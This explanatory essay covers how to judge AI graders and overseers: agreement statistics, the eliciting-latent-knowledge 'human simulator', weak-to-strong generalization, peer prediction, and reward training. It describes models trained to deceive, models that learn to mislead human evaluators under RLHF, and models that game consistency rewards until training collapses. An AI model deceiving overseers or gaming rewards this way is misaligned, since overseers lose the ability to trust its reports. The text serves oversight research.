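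Suppose she is sure that she should keep a promise to scatter a friend's ashes at sea. She also thinks promises bind us because breaking them disappoints the person we made them to. These views conflict because her friend is dead and can't be disappointed. She could decide that the promise no longer binds her. More likely, she will decide that a promise gives the person it was made to a claim that doesn't depend on how they would feel, and then work out what this implies for other promises.

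This is an elenchus she conducts on herself, but Rawls also allows her to trust some judgements more than others. Benson's Socrates has no way to choose between p and the premises, whereas her contradiction can count against a particular claim, as it did in the calculation where q, r and s started at 95%.

Critics asked where this initial trust comes from. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that firmly believing something doesn't make it credible, so making such beliefs coherent may only produce a more consistent fiction. His objection resembles the result about witnesses who have no credibility of their own.

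In the same year, Norman Daniels defended a wider version of the method, in which the person must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background theories about matters such as what people are like and what morality does in a society. He wanted these background theories to have some support that didn't come from the moral judgements they would be used to test. If everything rested on the same judgements, the fit would prove little, just as the second copy of Wittgenstein's newspaper doesn't confirm the first. Daniels also replied that it was too early to demand a full account of why moral judgements are credible, since people trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain why eyes are reliable.

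Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath took the objection further in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the view that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He holds it calmly, without hesitation and with nothing to gain. He could adjust his principles to fit it, follow the method perfectly and end up with a coherent view that is still absurd. We could avoid this by allowing only reasonable judgements as starting points. But then, Kelly and McGrath argue, the justification depends mainly on whatever makes those judgements reasonable, which the method doesn't explain.

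Some defenders reply that wide reflection would make the man give up his judgement, because he would have to explain why random killing matters when almost nothing else he knows about people supports it. That seems likely for anyone we would actually meet, but a strange enough person could also have strange background theories. T. M. Scanlon's defence of the method puts more weight on the starting judgements. They have to seem clearly true under good conditions for thinking about the matter, and the person has to keep asking whether they do. This makes the method more demanding, but it partly concedes the objection, since the starting judgements no longer get their credibility from coherence.

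Another reply is that no method can guarantee true results from every starting point. If the man has considered every argument and kept his view, he may have reasoned as well as anyone could and still be wrong. I find this a convincing defence of the method as a way to reason, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to believe the man, because his coherence gives her no reason to.

She is in a similar position with a chat model. Its judgements about cases come from what people wrote and what its makers rewarded, and it can supply principles to fit almost any of them. Rawls would not count a judgement that changes with who is asking, which excludes most verdicts from most of the assistants in the Brazilian debates. The verdicts that stayed the same for every user are better candidates, but assistants from several companies may share them because the companies used similar training.

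The model can still help her reach an equilibrium of her own. She can ask it for cases that her principle about promises handles badly, such as a promise to keep a dead friend's shop open when the losses are ruining his children. The model's answer about whether to close the shop matters little, because she can judge the case herself, as the boy could judge the square once Socrates had drawn the diagonals.

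## What does a high rate of agreement with human overseers show?

A company whose chat model answers thousands of questions a day doesn't have time to think through each one, so it may use a second model to grade the replies. To decide whether to trust the grader, the company compares a sample of the grader's verdicts with those of human overseers. If they match 90% of the time, the share of the grader's verdicts that are correct could still be far from 90%.

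### How people validate a model grader

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for validating a language model used as a grader. Several human overseers rate each item in a sample. The evaluators combine these ratings into one label per item, then measure how often the grader gives the same label. The labels serve as an answer key, although they are only the overseers' combined opinion.

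The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of replies on which the grader and the overseers give the same verdict. Raw agreement can be high even for a grader that doesn't read the replies. If people accept 90% of replies, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both parties kept their usual share of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. For the grader that accepts everything, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 90%, so kappa is 0. A second grader also agrees with people 90% of the time, but it accepts only 90% of replies. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

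Kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes. A grader that copied every one of an overseer's errors would have a kappa of 1.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as graders. The models and three people each judged whether 1,994 answers matched the reference answers fully, partly or not at all. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, had an average kappa of 0.813 with the same people, so it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. The chat version of GPT-5 averaged only 0.72.

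Han and colleagues suggest that graders like Mixtral may score higher because they are more reliable than a single person, or because they ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ. They acknowledge that their data can't settle which. GPT-5's lower score is just as hard to interpret, because the model might have made more mistakes or disagreed with people who were wrong. The graders also had reference answers, so their job was easier than that of a grader at a company with no answer key.

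The rate of agreement depends on which human verdicts the evaluators use. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier studies, mentions a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Raters can also make different mistakes even when their kappas are similar. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a Llama model to sort replies into four categories by what happened to a claim after a user disagreed with it. The model's kappa with a person was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. But when the two people agreed on a category, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. That figure was 85.2% when the categories were merged into two, claims kept and claims dropped.

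### When several verdicts are reasonable

Some items have no single correct answer. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, may depend on where people read it. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to choose one, and that people and models may choose differently.

Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear cases, and a careful reader could defend either verdict on the other 40. Grader A matches the human label on 48 of the clear cases and 36 of the unclear ones, or 84% overall. Grader B matches it on 57 of the clear cases but only 10 of the unclear ones, or 67% overall. Someone who validates graders in the usual way, by overall agreement, would choose A, even though B does better on the clear cases, which are the only ones where a verdict can be wrong.

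Guerdan and colleagues ask raters for every verdict they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In a test of five commercial models on a collection of online comments, the grader selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable verdicts. Their approach takes more work, but it avoids treating a forced choice as a fact.

### The limits on a grader's accuracy

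Suppose the overseer and the model answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each with one correct answer. The overseer is right on 80, and the model agrees with her on 85. On each of the 15 questions where they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

If all 15 disagreements fall on questions she got wrong, the model is right on those 15 and on the 80 she got right, for a total of 95. If they all fall on questions she got right, the model is right on only 65 and repeats all 20 of her errors. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

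If the overseer is right on a share h of the questions and the model agrees with her on a share r, the model's accuracy lies between |h + r − 1| and 1 − |h − r|. Let d be the share of questions that both get wrong. Both are right on r − d of the questions, and the model alone is right on 1 − h − d, so the model's accuracy is 1 − h + r − 2d. The smallest d that h and r allow gives the upper bound, and the largest gives the lower bound.

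For an overseer who is right 80% of the time, the limits are:

| Agreement with the overseer | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 74% | 54% | 94% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 85% | 65% | 95% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

If an overseer is right 80% of the time, higher agreement with that overseer always raises a model's lowest possible accuracy. Above 80%, more agreement also lowers the model's highest possible accuracy, because the model must be repeating some of the overseer's errors. If a company adjusted its grader until it agreed with this overseer every time, the grader would be right exactly 80% of the time.

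The company can calculate these limits only if it knows how often the overseer is right, which requires some questions with known answers.

### When agreement is suspiciously high

These ranges are wide because the number of errors the model and the overseer share is unknown. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is exactly h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m), where h is the overseer's accuracy and m is the model's. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with an overseer who is right 80% of the time on 74% of questions (0.72 + 0.02). A model that copies the overseer's answers is right only 80% of the time but agrees with her on every question.

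Even a perfect model would agree with this overseer only 80% of the time, because it would disagree whenever she was wrong. If her errors and the model's are independent, and she is right more often than not, agreement can't exceed her own accuracy. Agreement of 85% therefore means that they share errors, unless it is due to sampling error. With a sample of 50 questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a rate of 85% would be weak evidence of shared errors. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about two points.

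Lower agreement doesn't show that errors are independent. A 74% agreement rate could also come from a model that is right only 70% of the time and repeats 12 of the overseer's 20 errors.

People often compare how often a grader agrees with humans to how often two humans agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated grader on subjective tasks. But if two people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree with each other only 68% of the time, while a perfect grader agrees with each of them 80% of the time. A grader that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other might be more accurate than they are, or it might share their errors.

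If two equally accurate people grade a yes-or-no task with a kappa of 0.80 between them, each is right about 95% of the time, assuming that both verdicts are equally common and errors are independent. Under the same assumptions, a perfect grader would have a kappa of about 0.9 with each person, and a grader with Mixtral's 0.813 would be about as accurate as they are. This calculation is only rough, because the real task had three possible scores and the annotators, who had been through the same training, may well have shared some errors.

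Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other can also be a very low standard. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people judged whether models had given in to a challenge, and their kappa on 30 shared items was 0.395. The grader's kappas with people on these items were 0.405 to 0.469. *Beyond Social Pressure* attributes most of the disagreement to borderline cases, which is plausible, but agreement this low only weakly supports the grader's verdicts on those cases.

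### Three sources without an answer key

When three sources make independent errors, their agreement alone is enough to estimate each one's accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports that Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to infer the quality of labels. The simplest version of the method also assumes that each source mistakes a yes for a no as often as a no for a yes.

For a source with accuracy a, let x = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two sources agree with frequency r and their errors are independent, then 2r − 1 equals the product of their x values. Suppose the first and second sources agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.

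Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first source's x: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its x is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for the second source and 70% for the third. The agreement rates would be the same if the sources were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so we must also assume they do better than guessing.

Now suppose that the accuracies are the same, but the first two sources share enough errors to raise their agreement from 74% to 85%:

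| Source | True accuracy | Estimate from independent errors | Estimate after the first two share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Third | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The method overrates the first two sources because they make the same errors, and underrates the third because it doesn't. This could easily happen if the first two are language models with similar training and the third is a person.

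The human annotators and the grader in a validation study can also serve as the three sources. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people gave yes-or-no verdicts on 90 replies and agreed 88.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.76). The grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71). If the people are equally accurate, and all errors are independent and equally likely whether the correct verdict is yes or no, the people are right about 94% of the time and the grader about 92%. But the people and the grader all used the same rubric. If the people tend to misread it in the same way, the estimate of their accuracy is too high, and if the grader misreads it too, the estimate of its accuracy may also be too high.

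More elaborate versions relax some of these assumptions. In *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, Yao, Mathew and colleagues extended the Dawid–Skene model to answers from several language models. Their version uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers and accounts for how the answers' meanings are related. On three sets of open questions, it identified true answers and abstained from false ones better than the methods they compared it with.

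A cruder approach is to treat the majority answer as correct. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven models classify texts and estimated each model's skill by how often it matched the majority. They do not treat agreement as proof of validity, and on one set of encyclopedia summaries the majority matched the human labels almost perfectly. But the skill scores are circular, because each model helps to choose the majority answer. A model that is right when the other ten are wrong gets a lower score. Their measure of uncertainty then gives that model less weight, so its disagreement counts for less when it would have been a useful warning.

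These methods, like a panel's vote, can't detect an error that all the sources share. Li and Cai prove a version of this for supervisors whose labels train another model. In one of their examples, each of two supervisors produces the same labels in both of two possible situations, but the best mixture gives five-eighths of the weight to the first supervisor in one situation and to the second supervisor in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation applies.

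### Adding questions with known answers

Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels, which they call anchors, can supply the missing information. The company could do something similar by mixing 100 replies with known correct verdicts into the grader's ordinary work. If the grader gets 90 right, its accuracy on replies of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. This range is much narrower than the 65% to 95% from the agreement rate, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the grader.

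The company should have its overseers grade the same replies, then measure how often they are right and how often the grader repeats their errors. The replies that the overseers misgrade are the most useful, because a grader that copies the overseers would misgrade all of them, whereas one that is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the overseers would grade about 90% of them correctly. Ten such replies would be enough to tell the two graders apart.

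Questions with known answers are usually easier than the rest. Suppose overseers are right on 99% of the known-answer questions but only 80% of the others. A grader that copies the overseers' judgments will then score 99% on the known-answer questions, and so will many graders that are more accurate on the others. The company therefore can't tell from that score which kind of grader it has.

There is some evidence that graders do worse when the material changes. In the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but at only 0.24 after researchers had altered the concepts. Han and colleagues also cite JudgeBench, an earlier test that used difficult pairs of answers, with one correct answer in each pair. Many models that people considered strong graders did only slightly better than chance on it.

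The answers to harder questions sometimes become known later. The company could collect old photographs and descriptions of walls that builders have since opened, and have its grader mark replies using only what the homeowner knew beforehand. These walls wouldn't be typical either, since people mostly open the walls they want to remove, but at least some would have fooled an overseer.

### A model that reports what the overseer would believe

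Copying the overseer is a practical concern for people who train models on human labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor receives camera footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show after the plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond appears safe.

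Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might lead to a robber tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict this video correctly. People would therefore like to add a second part, the reporter, that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

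They can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope that it remains honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the vault into an answer that people can understand. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that belief.

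As long as people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish them. If people mislabel ten cases out of 1,000, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator.

After training, the system may produce plans that fool people into thinking the diamond is safe when it is gone. The translator will report that it is gone, but the simulator will report that it is safe, and the people watching will agree with the simulator. The simulator still agrees with people perfectly, but it is now wrong whenever they are. Adding known-answer questions from the simple cases would not expose the simulator, because it answers those correctly.

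Christiano and colleagues offer this as a case that a training method should be able to handle, not as a forecast. They say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the translator or the simulator. The translator might be easier to learn because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. The simulator also has to model human reasoning, though a language model trained on human writing may already be good at that.

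### Do strong models copy weak supervisors?

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for this kind of copying in an experiment where the correct answers were known. They trained a strong model, the student, on labels from a much weaker one, the supervisor. This was meant to resemble people supervising a model more capable than they are.

The students often became more accurate than their supervisors, but they also copied some of their errors. With the simplest training method, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If the two made errors independently, their agreement on yes-or-no questions could not exceed the accuracy of a supervisor that does better than guessing.

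A student can copy many of its supervisor's errors and still do better than the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its student agrees with it on 80. If the student repeats 15 of the supervisor's 30 errors, corrects the other 15 and makes 5 new ones, it gets 80 right. Someone who saw only the agreement rate could not tell this student from one that also agreed on 80 questions but repeated 25 of the errors and got 60 right.

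Longer training often made the student copy its supervisor more. When the gap between student and supervisor was largest, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor, reduced the copying. In a few cases, the student then matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

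Larger student models copied fewer of their weak supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to human supervisors. The students had not trained on large amounts of text written by the weak models, whereas future models will have trained on human text and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They may therefore copy human errors more easily than the students copied a small model's errors.

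Later work has tried to explain which errors students pick up. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several existing explanations for why students don't simply imitate their supervisors, including greater capacity and stopping the training early. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student is guaranteed under certain assumptions to beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if those assumptions hold.

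Li and Cai emphasise that the kind of error matters as well as its size. A student that can only learn straight lines will average out most of the error if its supervisor's labels scatter randomly around the correct line. But if the labels follow a line with the wrong slope, the student will learn that slope. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

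*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) examined whether the similarity between supervisor and student models predicted how much the student improved, using 12 supervisor-student pairs. Li and Cai take the results as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. An overseer whose knowledge is similar to the model's may therefore be a worse teacher than an equally accurate one whose knowledge differs.

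### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction, which is related to the "surprisingly popular" rule for groups, is another attempt to reward good answers without an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They measure how much an answer helps to predict what other models answer, instead of asking an overseer whether it is right.

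In each round, two models, the source and the target, answer a question, and a third, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source's score is the natural logarithm of the second probability minus that of the first. If its answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores about 0.92. If its answer is misleading and lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, it scores about −0.69. The models take turns in the roles, and the scores are added up.

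The reasoning is that a model with more information can help the expert predict what less informed models will answer, including their mistakes. If all participants start from the same assumptions about how answers are related, no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues show that this result holds approximately for large groups whose assumptions differ.

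In their main training experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was about sixty times smaller than the Llama model. Training on direct grades from a seven-billion-parameter model recovered less.

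This is an impressive result for such a weak expert, but the method rewards honesty rather than correctness. In the mathematics, an honest participant reports its own answer, which can be a misconception. If most models have learned that walls parallel to the joists carry no load, one model's statement of the rule will help the expert predict that the others will repeat it.

How closely the scores track accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. Across all subject areas, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues think the method works better in scientific subjects because the models' assumptions differ less there.

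Scores for individual answers were less informative. Their correlation with correctness was at best 0.19, and it fell to −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter expert. The scores vary continuously while an answer is either right or wrong, but this can explain only part of the result, although the researchers say it makes low correlations inevitable. If half the answers were right and evenly spread scores separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would be 0.87. The difference also doesn't explain a negative correlation.

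The method can also fail when at least half the participants are dishonest. In one test with four copies of a Llama model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were instructed to deceive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed when there were three.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. The company would therefore still need some replies that it could grade itself, preferably including a few that its overseers had misjudged.

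## Do the checks stay informative once models are trained to pass them?

A company that can measure how often its model repeats an answer, or how often overseers approve of one, can also train the model to score higher on that measure. This training should favour right answers, which tend to score well, but it equally favours anything else that raises the score. A model that answers "7" to every question passes any test of self-consistency or paraphrase consistency, and a model that argues well can win approval for a wrong answer.

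Suppose a company rewards stable answers and tests its model on the same kind of question three times:

| | Before training | Midway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Right answers that are stable | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that are stable | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| All answers that are stable | 66% | 88% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio of a stable answer | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
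| Chance that a stable answer is right | 82% | 72% | 65% |

The company sees stability rise from 66% to 100%, and the model has become slightly more accurate. But a stable answer from the final model is less likely to be right than a stable answer from the original. Before training, 34 of every 100 answers were unstable and 28 of those were wrong, so a user who asked again often got a useful warning. After training, she gets no warning because the answers no longer change.

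### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an often-cited experiment on training models for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers tried two reward models for the question task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chat replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests to check programs.

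The researchers then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes for each question, and ten students, who had ten minutes for each program. These evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
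| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. In the top row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, but it gives a rough upper limit on how strongly approval indicated a right answer. Evaluators can approve at most 100% of right answers, so the likelihood ratio in the middle row was at most 1/0.467, or 2.1, before training and 1.4 afterwards.

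The model's arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before training, the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. It did this less after training, so an evaluator who looked for contradictions within an argument would have found fewer.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the code and described them in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the passages so short that the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

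Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment in the middle row with a newer model, the full passages and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation, but they found that the program had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

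Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since human overseers often can't check everything, but not of asking a model about a passage it can't read. The human results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real, and note that products have shown this behaviour after training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

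The results of the original experiment and the repeat are consistent. If a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can raise the reward only through other features that affect the score, such as a confident argument with invented statistics. Once the reward model had the passage as input, giving correct answers became a good way to score well.

### Rewarding the majority answer

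A company can train on self-consistency by turning a majority vote into a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. They trained on the test questions themselves, but without the answer key. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
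|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the top row represents a rise from about four right answers to about twelve. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as when trained on the correct answers. Part of the improvement may come from more replies finishing within the 3,072-token limit, since training shortened a smaller model's replies to the easiest MATH-500 problems from about 2,300 tokens to about 600.

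On GPQA, the gains were much smaller and one model got slightly worse. Three of the four models started not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge for training to bring out. The four-option format may also have hurt, because it makes wrong answers more likely to match.

Zuo and colleagues explain the gains partly by how scattered the wrong answers were. Suppose 10 of a model's 64 answers give the same wrong number, 6 are right, and the other 48 are wrong and all different. The vote picks the wrong number, but those 48 answers still correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. If 50 answers had given the same wrong number and 8 had been scattered, only 12.5% of the rewards would have been correct. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

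That 92% overstates how good the training signal is. In the scattered example, every rewarded answer is wrong, and the 6 right answers get no reward. The model can't learn the right answer to such a question by training on it, so the improvement probably comes from questions where the vote was right and from habits that carry over to the other questions.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that training on one problem can help a model solve others. The researchers trained a small Qwen model separately on each of six problems, rewarding answers in which it was confident. The highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong, but the model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Those two may have been unusually easy to correct, because the model had also learned to solve them when trained on them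 directly.

### When the reward keeps rising

The gains can disappear with more questions and longer training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. For two of the training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers.

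On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 problems, the model trained for self-consistency peaked in accuracy after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. A model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. The self-consistency reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the first model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Its answers were now almost perfectly consistent across samples and questions, but that consistency was no evidence that they were right.

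A model rewarded only for whether its answers match can earn that reward by giving the same answer to every question. Rewording the questions wouldn't prevent this, since a model that always answers "7" will also answer "7" to every paraphrase. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains across different versions of the data, but also separates the source of the reward from the model as it changes, and reports that the combination greatly reduces collapse.

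He and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind the rise and fall. If the majority answer has probability p, a full round of training multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by a constant greater than 1 that depends on how strong the training is. With a constant of 1.5, an answer that starts at 40% reaches about 97% after ten rounds. In practice each step covers only part of a round, but it still raises the answer's probability. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Shapira and colleagues derived the same kind of multiplication for answers that agree with the user.

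They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, again rewarding confidence. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In longer training on DAPO, performance rose and then fell under each of five rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence. One reward made the replies too short, and two filled them with repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

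Taking more samples would not correct a majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these errors from votes that miss the most likely answer by chance, which more samples would correct.

Training on a small set of questions seems safer. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where it soon settled on its answers and had little left to learn. A study by He and colleagues also found that small sets prevent collapse. The training improved accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, but their model then gave the same answer to a question nearly every time, so a user could no longer tell its doubtful answers from its firm ones. A company could keep the original model's votes on each question, since a narrow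 majority among them would still be a reason for caution.

### Searching for truth by its logic

Logical consistency can also be an optimization target. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's internal activations without changing the model or using labeled answers.

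The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". It records the model's activity on both, then subtracts the average of each group, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't dominate the comparison. A small classifier, called a probe, assigns a probability of being true to each statement. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

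(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is the negation rule for forecasts. The second rewards confidence, which rules out a probe that assigns 50% to every claim. For a claim and its negation, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

A probe can also reach zero loss by tracking something other than truth. Suppose each question about a wall comes with a builder's opinion. A probe that tracks the builder assigns 1 to the statement he would accept and 0 to its opposite, so it satisfies both terms even when he is wrong. Any assignment of yes or no to the questions does equally well, including the one that gets every answer wrong. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, and only one is correct on every question.

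The method therefore works only if truth stands out in the model's activity. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method as assuming that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed. The best-known criticism of that assumption is *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 work as finding that the search could easily pick out the opinion of a character in the prompt, or the presence of some irrelevant words, instead of correctness.

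Canavan and colleagues tested this and several other methods on more realistic material, using Llama 3.1 models. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Another test asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning better than by truth.

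They also mixed mathematical claims with claims about what governments should do. A good method would have given the political claims intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident on these as on the mathematical ones. A confident score therefore doesn't show that a question has a definite answer.

### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximisation, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which negations are correct and the model can also predict each label from the others. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every claim, and a program resolves contradictions in favour of the more probable labels. The program then divides the claims into groups. For each group, it trains the model on the other groups, has the model relabel that group, and resolves any new contradictions. It then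 starts another round with the new labels.

Random labels would fail this test because the labels of some claims would not help predict the rest. According to Canavan and colleagues, models trained on labels chosen without an answer key to pass the test did as well as models trained on correct labels, at least with small training sets. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this result by treating coherence as a preference for labels that are simple to describe using the original model, which keeps the trained model from fitting chance patterns in its data.

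A simple description can be false. For example, "walls parallel to the joists carry no load" is easier to learn than the truth, and labels that follow it predict each other very well. Canavan and colleagues point out that, in general, such methods find whatever concept is prominent in the model, which may not be the concept the user wanted.

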